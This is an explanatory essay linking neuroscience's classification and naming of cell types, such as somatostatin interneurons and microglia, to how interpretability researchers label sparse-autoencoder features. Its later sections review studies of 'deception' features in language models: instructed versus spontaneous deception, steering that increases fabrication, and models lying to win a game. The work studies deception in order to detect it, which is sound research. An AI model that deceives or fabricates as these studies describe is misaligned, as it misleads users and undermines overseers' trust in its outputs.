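### One strain for all somatostatin cells

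To control a chosen group of neurons, biologists often breed mice that make an enzyme called Cre only in cells where a particular gene is active. They then inject a virus carrying the gene for a light-sensitive channel. Only cells with Cre can make the channel, so shining light on the brain makes those cells fire.

Agmon and Barth describe how this method shaped research on somatostatin cells. Researchers already had three strains of mice in which different subsets of these cells glowed green, but the glow only helped them find the cells. A later strain put Cre in every somatostatin cell, so researchers could switch the cells on or off in a behaving animal. Most studies that used this popular strain treated the cells as one group instead of separating the subsets marked in the earlier strains.

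Pooling different types of neurons can hide large differences in their connections. In *Complementary networks of cortical somatostatin interneurons enforce layer specific control*, Naka, Veit and colleagues (2019) measured how often somatostatin cells in layer 5 inhibited excitatory cells in slices of mouse cortex. Martinotti cells, whose fibers rise to the surface of the cortex, inhibited 52% of the excitatory cells tested in layer 5 and 6% of those in layer 4. Non-Martinotti cells, whose fibers mostly end in and around layer 4, inhibited 3% in layer 5 and 54% in layer 4. When the researchers treated the somatostatin cells as one group, the rates were 28% in layer 5 and 27% in layer 4.

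Pooling subtypes can also leave a result open to several explanations. *Context-dependent effects of SOM neurons to enhance the responses of corticocollicular neurons* found that somatostatin cells in the auditory cortex suppressed responses to sound in one kind of neuron and enhanced them in another. Different subtypes of somatostatin cell might produce the two effects, but the researchers would need tools that target each subtype to find out.

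### Switching on one subtype at a time

Naka and colleagues also used light to activate the two kinds of cell separately in live mice. They used a form of Cre that works only in cells with green fluorescent protein, which let them control the glowing cells in two of the older strains. X94 marks non-Martinotti cells, and X98 marks Martinotti cells. They recorded from the cortex while each mouse touched a bar with its whiskers. The table gives the average firing rates of cells that were probably excitatory, in spikes per second, without and with the light.

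| Layer | Non-Martinotti cells activated | Martinotti cells activated |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 3.4 → 1.5 | 2.4 → 1.2 |
| 4 | 3.8 → 2.3 | 2.3 → 2.0 |
| 5 | 5.9 → 5.6 | 6.4 → 4.5 |

Activating non-Martinotti cells reduced firing by 39% in layer 4 and 5% in layer 5. Activating Martinotti cells reduced it by 13% and 30%. In layer 2/3 the reductions were nearly the same, at 56% and 50%. Non-Martinotti cells rarely connect to excitatory cells in layer 2/3, so they probably reduce firing there indirectly, by inhibiting the layer 4 cells that excite it. Someone who recorded only in layer 2/3 might have concluded that the two subtypes do the same thing.

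Cells at opposite ends of a continuum could also have different effects, so different effects alone would not show a gap between the subtypes. Naka and colleagues looked for separate evidence of a gap by stimulating small spots in slices where any somatostatin cell could respond. They searched for single cells that inhibited both members of a pair of excitatory cells. They found at least one such cell for 7 of 10 pairs within layer 5, but none for 10 pairs with one cell in layer 4 and the other in layer 5. If the subtypes blended into each other, some cells should have inhibited both layers.

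The strains do not match the subtypes exactly. When the team sequenced 188 of the marked cells from X94 mice, 102 fell into one cluster and most of the rest fell into two others. The X98 strain also marks somewhat different Martinotti cells from those in the slice experiments. The results therefore support dividing the cells into two broad kinds, but they do not show that each cluster within those kinds has its own role.

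Sst-Chodl cells are a much rarer subtype with a more distinctive effect. They make up less than 1% of the cortex's inhibitory neurons, but their fibers cross millimeters of cortex. In *Neocortical long-range inhibition promotes cortical synchrony and sleep*, Ratliff, Terral and colleagues (2026) targeted these cells by requiring two genes to be active instead of one. The cells were most active during slow-wave sleep and quiet wakefulness, and activating them made mice sleep. *A cortical pathway to sleep*, a commentary on this work, notes that stimulating Sst-Chodl cells strengthened the slow brain waves typical of deep sleep, while stimulating Martinotti cells in the same way did not. Grouping both types with all other somatostatin cells would hide this difference.

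An average over all somatostatin cells can also be correct but misleading. In *Long-lasting, subtype-specific regulation of somatostatin interneurons during sensory learning*, Mosso, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained mice to expect water after a puff of air on their whiskers. Over ten days, the somatostatin cells' average response to the puff fell from 1.2 to 0.75 (relative change in fluorescence). In other mice, the team used a virus to mark the somatostatin cells that express the gene Calb2. The marked cells' responses fell to 46% of their starting level, while the other somatostatin cells showed no significant decline. The virus may have missed some Calb2 cells, leaving them in the unmarked group and making the two groups look more alike than they are.

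Neuroscientists can't yet run such tests on every proposed type, because a single gene rarely marks only one subtype. For example, a strain that relies on Calb2 alone also marks a different class of inhibitory cell. In 2024 Agmon and Barth listed ways to individually target only five of the ten supertypes in the neocortex. Clusters below that level may lack a known function partly because nobody has been able to control them separately.

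### Few functional categories in the cortex

Recordings of ordinary activity seem to support the opposite conclusion. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for groups of neurons with similar responses in recordings from 43 areas of mouse cortex. The mice had to turn a wheel to move an image to the center of a screen. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each of about 14,000 neurons responded to eight variables, including the image's side and contrast, the mouse's choice and whisker movements, and the reward. Each neuron's response profile was therefore a point in eight-dimensional space.

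Within each area, the team used k-means to group the neurons and calculated a silhouette score, which is high when neurons are close to the others in their cluster and far from the nearest neurons outside it. Because k-means returns clusters even when there are none, the team ran the same procedure on artificial neurons drawn from a single bell-shaped distribution with the same average, spread and correlations as the real data. The team counted an area as having functional categories only if its score was significantly higher than the scores for the artificial neurons.

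Only three of the areas with at least 50 suitable neurons passed: the primary visual area, the primary auditory area and one part of the primary touch area. In a frontal area, k-means returned groups that looked meaningful, including one driven mainly by whisker movement, but the artificial neurons scored just as well. Scores tended to fall from sensory areas toward areas more involved in cognition, with a correlation of −0.63.

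Clusters appeared when the team pooled neurons from all the areas that had failed the test, so the method can detect them. In *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, Posani compares this to a map of voters, which has clear regional blocs but shows a mixture of opinions up close. *Functional organization and natural scene responses across mouse visual cortical areas*, which used a different method and different stimuli, found that responses in the visual area varied smoothly, so even that area may not be a firm exception.

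Posani and colleagues did not know each neuron's molecular type, so their findings do not show that molecular types are unreal. They grouped neurons by what makes them fire, whereas Naka and colleagues tested how a neuron's firing affects other cells. Two non-Martinotti cells could respond to different parts of the task because they receive different inputs, and both could still inhibit layer 4. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* reports that Posani's team left the relation between molecular types and function to future work.

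The test could also easily miss a rare type. A sample of 100 cortical neurons would contain, on average, less than one Sst-Chodl cell, too few to form a cluster. But the findings challenge one of Agmon and Barth's predictions. If most common types had their own characteristic activity during a task, more areas should have passed the test.

The prediction does hold for some cells. In *A cell-type-specific error-correction signal in the posterior parietal cortex*, Green, Bruno and colleagues (2023) used a virus that marks a genetically defined subset of somatostatin cells. As mice ran through a virtual maze, these cells tended to fire together when a mouse was correcting its course after turning the wrong way. Stimulating some of them excited others in the subset but not the remaining somatostatin cells. However, the subset includes some cells from at least three supertypes, and about a quarter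 of the unmarked somatostatin cells had similar activity. These results support grouping the marked cells together, but they don't confirm the taxonomy's boundaries.

The closest counterpart to one of these neurons in an artificial network is a single unit, not a feature. The Zuckerman Institute explains that it is hard to tell from one neuron which variables the brain represents, but possible from a population. Interpretability researchers look for directions across many units for much the same reason, so a shortage of specialized neurons is not evidence against features.

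### Removing and adding a feature

Interpretability researchers can intervene on a feature in two main ways. Ablation removes it. If feature i is active at strength zᵢ and points in direction dᵢ, ablation replaces the activations h with

h − zᵢdᵢ

and the rest of the network runs as usual. The masking of stable and unstable features was a form of ablation applied to many features at once. Steering adds the feature's direction, whether or not the feature is active:

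h + αdᵢ

The researcher chooses the strength, α.

A good label does not guarantee that steering will have the expected effect. Jedryszek and Crook steered features in Pythia 70M at a strength of 5 while the model wrote text, and used another language model to judge whether the text became more closely related to the feature's label. It did in 6.3% of 900 attempts with an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE), and in 13.0% of 555 attempts with an SAE trained with a penalty on large weights. The second figure excludes 115 of the 300 sampled features because they had no valid label. Counting those as failures would lower the rate to 8.0%.

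How well a label predicted when a feature fires was only weakly correlated with steering success (0.06 for the ordinary SAE and 0.14 for the other). These results come from a small model and a single steering strength, so a failure to steer is weak evidence that a label is wrong. But they show that researchers need to test what a feature does separately from when it fires.

Ablating a feature can also leave behavior unchanged, either because the network doesn't use the feature or because it has another route to the same output. Green and colleagues saw no noticeable change in the mice's behavior when they stimulated their subset of cells, even though the cells' normal activity was closely tied to course corrections. Because of feature absorption, a "dog" feature may not fire on labradors. Ablating it there then removes nothing, even if the network does use a "dog" variable for labradors.

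### Three claims about a feature

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, distinguish kinds of evidence that researchers often run together. Applied to a feature labeled "deception", their distinctions separate three claims:

1. The feature correlates with deception, so it tends to fire on deceptive text.
2. Changing the feature changes how deceptive the model's output is.
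3. The network uses the feature as a unit, meaning that it corresponds to a variable through which the network produces this behavior.

Accurate predictions of when the feature fires support the first claim but not the second, because something else could cause both the feature's activity and the deceptive output. Ablation or steering can support the second claim for the prompts and strengths that researchers test, but not the third. A steering direction might combine several concepts or produce its effect by a route the network doesn't normally use.

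Joshi and colleagues base their argument on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder" of causal questions. Its first two rungs correspond to the first two claims. The third concerns what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether a model that gave a harmful answer would have refused if one activation had been different. Answering that question would still not establish that the network uses a feature as a unit. To show this, they would want evidence that the direction has the same effect on new kinds of text, affects little else, and combines predictably with other changes to the network.

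Interpretability papers often seem to make claims that go beyond their evidence. Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them, and found that readers could take about half to mean more than the evidence supported. They judged a claim's strength partly from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely, so the count reflects unclear wording as well as unsupported conclusions.

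A researcher who claims that a network uses "deception" as a unit is also making a claim about the right level of splitting. A claim leaves that level open if it could be true of both a broad "deception" feature in a small SAE and narrower "fraud" and "white lies" features in a larger one.

### Why steering works at more than one level

Suppose a network represents deception along a direction s, and details specific to fraud and to white lies along directions f and w. All three are at right angles and have a length of 1. A larger SAE has learned two features that each include part of s:

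fraud = 0.8s + 0.6f

white lies = 0.8s + 0.6w

Steering with either the fraud feature or the white-lie feature at a strength of 5 moves the activations 4 units along s. A broad "deception" feature that points along s would do the same at a strength of 4. If a researcher measures only how deceptive the output is, and deceptiveness depends only on the activations' position along s, all three features will work equally well at these strengths. The result can't show whether the network also uses the difference between fraud and white lies.

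Now suppose the network has no general variable for deception and uses only f and w. A small SAE might still learn a "deception" feature halfway between them. Steering with it at a strength of 5 would add about 3.5 units along each, and the output would contain more fraud and more white lies. A judge would correctly rate the output as more deceptive, even though the network has no general variable for deception.

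Activating all somatostatin neurons may change a mouse's behavior, and so may activating a single subtype. An effect at either level of classification does not show that the other is wrong. Naka and colleagues could tell the subtypes apart because they recorded from several layers, including two where the subtypes' connections predicted different effects.

### Testing siblings after a split

Some of the evidence on feature splitting comes from interventions. For example, when Chanin and colleagues ablated the feature for "short", they found that this narrow feature affected the model's answer through a broader property, the word's first letter. This is consistent with the network using the first letter as a variable, but it doesn't show whether sibling features have separate roles.

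A direct test would compare a parent feature from a small SAE with its children from a larger one, in the same network and on the same prompts. Researchers would choose several outputs in advance, as Naka and colleagues chose several cortical layers. If a "deception" feature splits into a fraud feature and a white-lies feature, the outputs might be whether the model misstates a fact, whether it predicts words about money and crime, and whether it predicts words about sparing someone's feelings. All three features might affect whether the model misstates a fact. If the network uses the split, the fraud feature should have a larger effect on predicting words about money and crime, and the white-lies feature on predicting words about sparing someone's feelings.

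Swapping the features would be more informative than adding each one. On text where the fraud feature is active at a strength of 5, researchers could remove it and add the white-lies feature at the same strength. In the example above, the activations would keep their 4 units along s, lose 3 units along f and gain 3 along w. If later layers respond only to s, the output should not change. If it does change, the network responds to the difference between the two features.

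Any large change to the activations may disturb the output, so researchers should compare the swap with changes of the same size in random directions. They should also test the swap on text where both features could plausibly occur, because otherwise the model might be reacting to an activation it would never normally produce. A further check is to mix the two features in different proportions. If the output changes gradually as the mixture shifts from one to the other, the network distinguishes the features, but there may be no natural boundary between them, as with Llama's days of the week.

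The concepts must also vary independently across the texts. Joshi and colleagues point out that researchers can't separately identify two concepts that always change together in the data, such as a text's sentiment and its topic. If every example of fraud is serious and every white lie is trivial, the swap could be testing seriousness. To rule that out, researchers would need some petty frauds and some white lies with grave consequences.

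The test could support both lumping and splitting. The shared part of the two features might control whether the network states something false, while the parts that differ control what it writes next. In that case, "deception", "fraud" and "white lies" would each name something the network uses, but for different outputs. If the swap changed none of the outputs researchers measured, they would have no evidence from intervention for separate labels. The two features could still differ in their effect on an output nobody had measured, just as the two kinds of somatostatin cell would have looked alike in layer 2/3.

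## How names are given, revised and used

Biologists name groups of cells long before they finish testing whether the groups are real. Some of their naming habits have made mistakes easy to correct, while others have misled people for decades. Interpretability researchers also usually label features before they know whether the features recur, split or affect anything.

### Types as probabilities and levels

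In 2005, neuroscientists met in Cajal's hometown in Spain to classify the inhibitory neurons of the cortex. They agreed on terms for describing a neuron's shape, electrical behavior and molecules, but not on a list of types. *A community-based transcriptomics classification and nomenclature of neocortical cell types* (Yuste, Hawrylycz and colleagues, 2020) attributes the failure partly to small samples, often of only dozens of cells. Researchers also disagreed about which measurement should be the standard. Most agreed on what a chandelier cell was, but the idea of a basket cell was much less clear.

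Yuste and colleagues proposed building one taxonomy of the cortex from gene activity and adding other measurements as they become available. Each cell would have a probability of belonging to each type. Suppose a gene's activity averages 10 in type A and 20 in type B, and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 in each. A cell with an activity of 14 has a 65% chance of belonging to type A if the two types are equally common, and an 88% chance if type A is four times as common. A method that puts every cell in exactly one type would assign this cell to A in both cases, without recording the difference in probability.

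A 65% probability that a cell belongs to a type might mean that the measurement is too noisy to identify the type, or that the cell lies between two types, and the probability alone isn't enough to tell which. Yuste and colleagues expect the cortex to contain both sharp and gradual borders between types, and they argue that adopting a rigid definition too early would hide the variation.

Their taxonomy would also have levels, so a lumper and a splitter could use different levels without contradicting each other. Watson similarly matched Hooker's species to Jordan's genera. But levels help only if the two sides agree on where the boundaries are. Some of the fly types that Schlegel and colleagues proposed recombined neurons from several old types, and no choice of level can reconcile the two sets. Yuste and colleagues acknowledge that a simple tree may not capture the relations among cell types.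 A tree fits features even less well, since they can merge as well as split in a larger dictionary.

### Serial numbers and names

Many papers number their clusters. *Common cell type nomenclature for the mammalian brain* (Miller, Gouwens and colleagues, 2020) gives "interneuron 1" and "Ex1" as examples. Readers need the original paper's figures and tables to know what such a name means, and "interneuron 1" may be a different cell type in another paper.

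Naming a cluster after a gene gives readers more information but can mislead them. Yuste and colleagues point out that sequencing can miss a cluster's most specific gene in some of its cells, and that the best marker in one species often fails in another. Other cells may also express the gene, as with Calb2.

In *Neuron Names*, Shepherd, Marenco and colleagues (2019) propose including many of a neuron's properties in its name. Miller and colleagues quote one such name, "Neocortex M1 L6 CT pyramidal, Zfpm2 non-adapt GLU". It refers to a pyramid-shaped cell in layer 6 of the primary motor cortex that projects to the thalamus, expresses the gene Zfpm2, fires without slowing down and releases glutamate. The name specifies the cell's properties exactly, but it is long, and later work may contradict any part of it. Shepherd and colleagues also recommend distinguishing a neuron's label from its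 definition and from its other properties. They note that most common neuron names have no proper definition and that many, such as "horizontal", refer to something inessential.

Miller and colleagues at the Allen Institute give each cluster a unique identifier, which the institute compares to a serial number, and let the cluster have several names. In their standard, a taxonomy is the output of one algorithm applied to one dataset. For example, CCN201910120 identifies a taxonomy dated October 12, 2019, and CS201910120_1 identifies a group of cells within it. One field holds the name that researchers use in their paper, and another holds a name shared by matching clusters in different taxonomies. Other fields record who assigned each name and where the cluster was first described.

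The standard calls each cluster a "provisional cell type". An earlier version, the Allen Institute's *Cell Type Nomenclature*, deliberately omits a field for "cell type name" because people mean different things by the term. It records the clustering software's version and settings, and the threshold for the tree.

Sst-Chodl cells, the rare neurons that promote sleep, show how the naming system handles methods that differ in resolution. Researchers classified cells from the motor cortex by gene activity and by two chemical measurements of their DNA. In mice, each method gave a single Sst-Chodl cluster, so all three clusters share a name. In humans, one of the DNA methods gave a broader cluster that matched seven gene-activity clusters, including Sst-Chodl. The researchers listed all seven in the broad cluster's record but did not name it Sst-Chodl, so readers can trace the rare type without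 mistaking the larger group for it.

Miller and colleagues propose comparing new taxonomies with a reference taxonomy and periodically replacing the reference. Yuste and colleagues want a committee of experts to manage the revisions, much as geneticists release new versions of a reference genome. Readers of an old paper could then use its identifiers to look up which cells it described, even if the names have changed.

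### Types and passing states

Yuste and colleagues quote a Basque proverb, "that which has a name exists", to show why names matter. Names can also mislead, as they did with microglia, the brain's resident immune cells. Researchers long divided microglia into "resting" and "activated" cells, and divided the activated ones into M1 cells, which promote inflammation, and M2 cells, which protect and repair tissue. *Microglia states and nomenclature* (Paolicelli, Sierra and colleagues, 2022) argues that these divisions held the field back, because microglia have many more states and functions than these names describe.

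The name "resting" microglia is inaccurate. *New insight on microglia activation in neurodegenerative diseases and therapeutics* describes imaging in which these cells constantly extend and retract at about 1.5 micrometers per minute. The division of microglia into M1 and M2 also failed when researchers measured single cells. According to *Microglial Drivers of Alzheimer's Disease Pathology*, one cell often expresses markers of both.

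The fixed names also made it easier to overlook how strongly microglia respond to their surroundings. The Transmitter's *Where do cell states end and cell types begin?* reports this criticism from a consensus paper on microglia, then points out that the paper makes the same mistake by describing neurons as "fixed and terminally differentiated". After activity, neurons also change which genes they use, sometimes for a long time.

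Persistent markers can help separate a cell's type from its state. According to The Scientist, a marker of type should be present in every state of that type, while a marker of state comes and goes and may appear in several types. Ordinary clustering can confuse the two because it puts each cell in a single group. Dylan Kotliar and colleagues instead described each cell as a combination of gene programs. In the visual cortex of mice kept in the dark or exposed to light, they found programs that depended on activity, some of them shared across cell types.

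Kotliar's programs resemble the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), since several can be active at once. A biologist who labels a program has to ask whether it reflects what a cell is or what the cell is currently doing. A similar question applies to a feature labeled "deception".

### Features whose meaning depends on context

A feature's direction is the same in every prompt, but its activity may indicate different things. A "deception" feature might be active because the text describes a liar, because a user has asked the model to lie, or because the model is misleading the user without being asked.

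*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compared a model's activations under instructions to answer truthfully and under instructions to deceive. At each layer, the researchers picked the two features that differed most between these conditions. In layer 16, a feature was active almost only under truthful instructions. In layer 32, the pattern reversed, with strong activity under deceptive instructions. The researchers call such features "deception-associated", but they selected them for this difference, and a feature that merely detects an instruction to lie would behave the same way.

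Another experiment, in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), compared instructed deception with deception that nobody had asked for. The researchers extracted directions from each kind without using an SAE, then subtracted them from the activations while the model responded to prompts that did not ask it to deceive. A judge scored how much the model fabricated. The table gives results for the two directions taken from the model's responses and for six random directions.

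| Direction subtracted | No steering | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | 6.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Spontaneous deception | 6.2 | 2.3 | 20.4 |
| Random (range) | 6.2 | 4.5–7.0 | 4.1–10.5 |

At the lower strength, both directions reduced fabrication. At the higher strength, subtracting the spontaneous direction more than tripled fabrication, although the judge still rated the text almost perfectly coherent. Someone who knew only that both were "deception directions" could not have predicted this. A useful label would specify whether the examples came from instructed or spontaneous deception, and at what strengths researchers tested the direction.

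Shepherd and colleagues faced a similar problem with neurons whose properties depend on their state, and recommended including the context in the name. The feature that fires on islands and beaches in web text and on nested indentation in code could have a separate label for each kind of text. Without separate labels, a researcher might treat its activity in code as an error, or assume that the model links code to beaches.

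### How researchers write and score labels

Researchers can score a label written by a language model by giving another model the label and a mixture of passages, then asking which passages activate the feature. Labels for random networks can also score well, and any score depends heavily on the mixture. For example, the test is easy for a "deception" label if the passages that don't activate the feature are recipes and weather reports.

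Labels also vary widely in quality. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists feature 45033 of a Goodfire SAE for the language model Llama 3.3 70B under the automatic label "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres", which combines a clothing brand, the German for "dentures", electric bicycles and the French for "trees". The page names the model that generated this label but shows no score for the label. Feature 44875 in the same SAE has no label, only a button for generating one.

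The evidence for a rare feature can be very limited. Neuronpedia draws its examples for this SAE from 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 1.28 million tokens. A feature that fires on one token in a million would have about one example.

Neuronpedia identifies each feature by its model, layer, SAE and feature number, which together work something like the Allen Institute's serial numbers. This identifier stays the same when the feature's label changes. Many labels have changed, for example when Neuronpedia refreshed its automatic labels for Gemma Scope. A paper that gives only a feature's label could therefore become hard to follow, because the label may have been dropped or given to a different feature.

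Readers also can't be sure how much a label covers if the dictionary size is missing. "Deception" might name a broad feature in a small SAE, or what remains of that feature in a large SAE after narrower features have absorbed some of its cases. If the seed is missing, readers can't tell whether a matching feature in another SAE is independent evidence or the result of both SAEs sharing a starting point.

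The layer matters because a network can have several features for the same word. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) looked for features that affect a model's answers about which emotion a text conveys, and found an average of 3.3 per emotion in each layer. A model may therefore have no single "fear feature", and two papers that mention one could be describing different features.

### Deception features and reports of consciousness

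In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) used labeled features to investigate what a model's statements about its own experience mean. They first prompted seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models to focus on their own focusing, then asked about any direct subjective experience. Six models reported an experience in 66 to 100% of trials, but almost never after control prompts, such as one about Roman history. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, reported one in every trial, and also did so when asked without an earlier prompt.

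These reports could have been roleplay. To test this, Berg and colleagues chose features of Llama 3.3 70B whose labels concerned deception or roleplay. They gave the model the self-referential prompt and asked whether it was conscious, urging it to answer honestly. In each trial, they either suppressed or amplified two to four of these features. The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of the 50 trials with suppression and 16% of the 50 with amplification. It never claimed this after the control prompts, with either suppression or amplification, which counts against the idea that suppression simply makes the model answer "yes".

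Berg and colleagues reasoned that if the claims were roleplay, amplifying the features should have produced more such claims. They concluded that the results, taken at face value, imply that models may be roleplaying when they *deny* having experiences. They did not regard this as direct evidence of consciousness. They acknowledged that suppressing the features might partly undo the training that teaches models to deny being conscious, and that a model could imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as roleplay.

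The conclusion depends on the labels correctly describing what the features do when researchers change them. One of the six features shown in the paper has a label about maintaining roleplay by concealing an artificial nature. Amplifying this feature made the model deny having experiences, although the label might suggest that the model would claim to have them, as a human would. Berg and colleagues can reply that the denial is itself the deception. But the label may also describe the feature's effect poorly, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

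Berg and colleagues also tested the features on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model scored 0.44 with suppression and 0.20 with amplification, and suppression gave the higher score in 28 of 29 categories. This is good evidence that the features affect more than talk about consciousness, but weaker evidence that they control honesty, because the judge had to mark each answer "truthful" or "deceptive", with no option for an honest mistake. The comparison also doesn't show whether suppression made the model more accurate than usual or amplification made it less accurate.

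### A record for one label

The table below applies the biologists' practices to one of these features, using only what Berg and colleagues report. It is only an illustration, since interpretability researchers have no such standard.

| Entry | What the study reports |
|---|---|
| Label | "Acts of deception and dishonesty" |
| Source | An SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, used through Goodfire's programming interface; no layer, dictionary size or seed |
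| Level and parent | Nothing |
| Children in larger dictionaries | Nothing |
| Reappearance rate | Nothing |
| Second measurement | None for this feature alone; on TruthfulQA, groups of related features gave 0.44 with suppression and 0.20 with amplification |
| Effect of intervention | After the self-referential prompt, suppression made claims of consciousness nearly universal and amplification made them much rarer |
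| Known exceptions | For groups of related features, no claims of consciousness after any control prompt, with either treatment |

Goodfire's public releases may supply part of the source entry. Goodfire states that its programming interface uses the SAEs it has released, so Berg and colleagues probably used the one released for this model. According to Goodfire's model card, that SAE takes its input from layer 50 and has about 121 features active at a time. Researchers could therefore train more SAEs on that layer to fill in the entries for children and reappearance rate.

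The blank entries limit how far the conclusion extends, though they do not mean the label is wrong. A feature can have a strong effect even if no other SAE contains it, because the intervention changes the model's activations directly. But if, for example, the feature has children that affect the answers differently, "deception" would be too broad a name for whatever produced the result.

The intervention entry also lacks a comparison with randomly chosen features. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) describes work by Korznikov and colleagues in which random-feature baselines performed about as well as trained SAEs, including on tests of causal editing. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) includes such a comparison, steering its deception features and then random groups of the same number of other features from the same dictionary. Berg and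 colleagues could do the same with random groups of two to four features. A gap of 80 percentage points may well survive that test, but without it nobody knows how often unrelated features would produce a similar gap.

The exceptions should eventually include results from other studies. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) found that features automatically labeled as related to deception, some of them from Goodfire's SAEs for Llama models, seldom fired when models lied to win a game. If this feature was among them, its record should include that result.

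### Whether labels should use mental words

Some people would object to using words such as "deception" and "fear" at all. A person who deceives someone tries to make them believe something the deceiver thinks is false, and fear, in ordinary speech, is a feeling. A record could be complete and still not show that the model has beliefs, intentions or feelings. Stanford's Luo Lab, which studies the brain, raises a related doubt in its comment on a study of emotion in a language model. The lab considers it debatable whether emotional computations in such a model can reveal anything about those in a biological brain.

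*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotion *concepts*. A model can represent the concept of fear when it reads a ghost story, whether or not it is ever afraid. "Concept of fear" is therefore a safer label than "fear", though using it still requires evidence that the feature represents fear rather than, say, danger.

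Supporters of labeling features with mental words can reply that provisional names have worked well in biology. The name "chandelier cell" describes what the cell looks like and has helped generations of researchers find the same cells and pool what they learned. Using only numbers as names would avoid unwarranted implications, but a researcher checking a model for deception needs some way to find the relevant features among many thousands.

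This is a good reason to let people search for features by mental words, but the biological names that lasted were mostly ones that did not imply a function. Sst-Chodl cells are named after two genes, so researchers could discover their role in sleep without renaming them. "Resting" microglia were named for what they supposedly did, and the name was wrong. The label "deception" is more like "resting" because it suggests what the model is doing, and Berg and colleagues' argument relies on that suggestion.

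Separating the label from the definition, as Shepherd and colleagues recommend, would help. The feature could keep "deception" as a search term, while its definition described only the conditions under which it fires and the effects of changing it. Researchers would then have to argue from the definition. But some readers will still see only the label, and a correction may take a long time to reach them. *Microglial Labeling in Mouse Spinal Cord Injury*, a review from October 2026, notes that researchers still use the categories "resting" and "activated" in many cases, four years after the experts' consensus against them.
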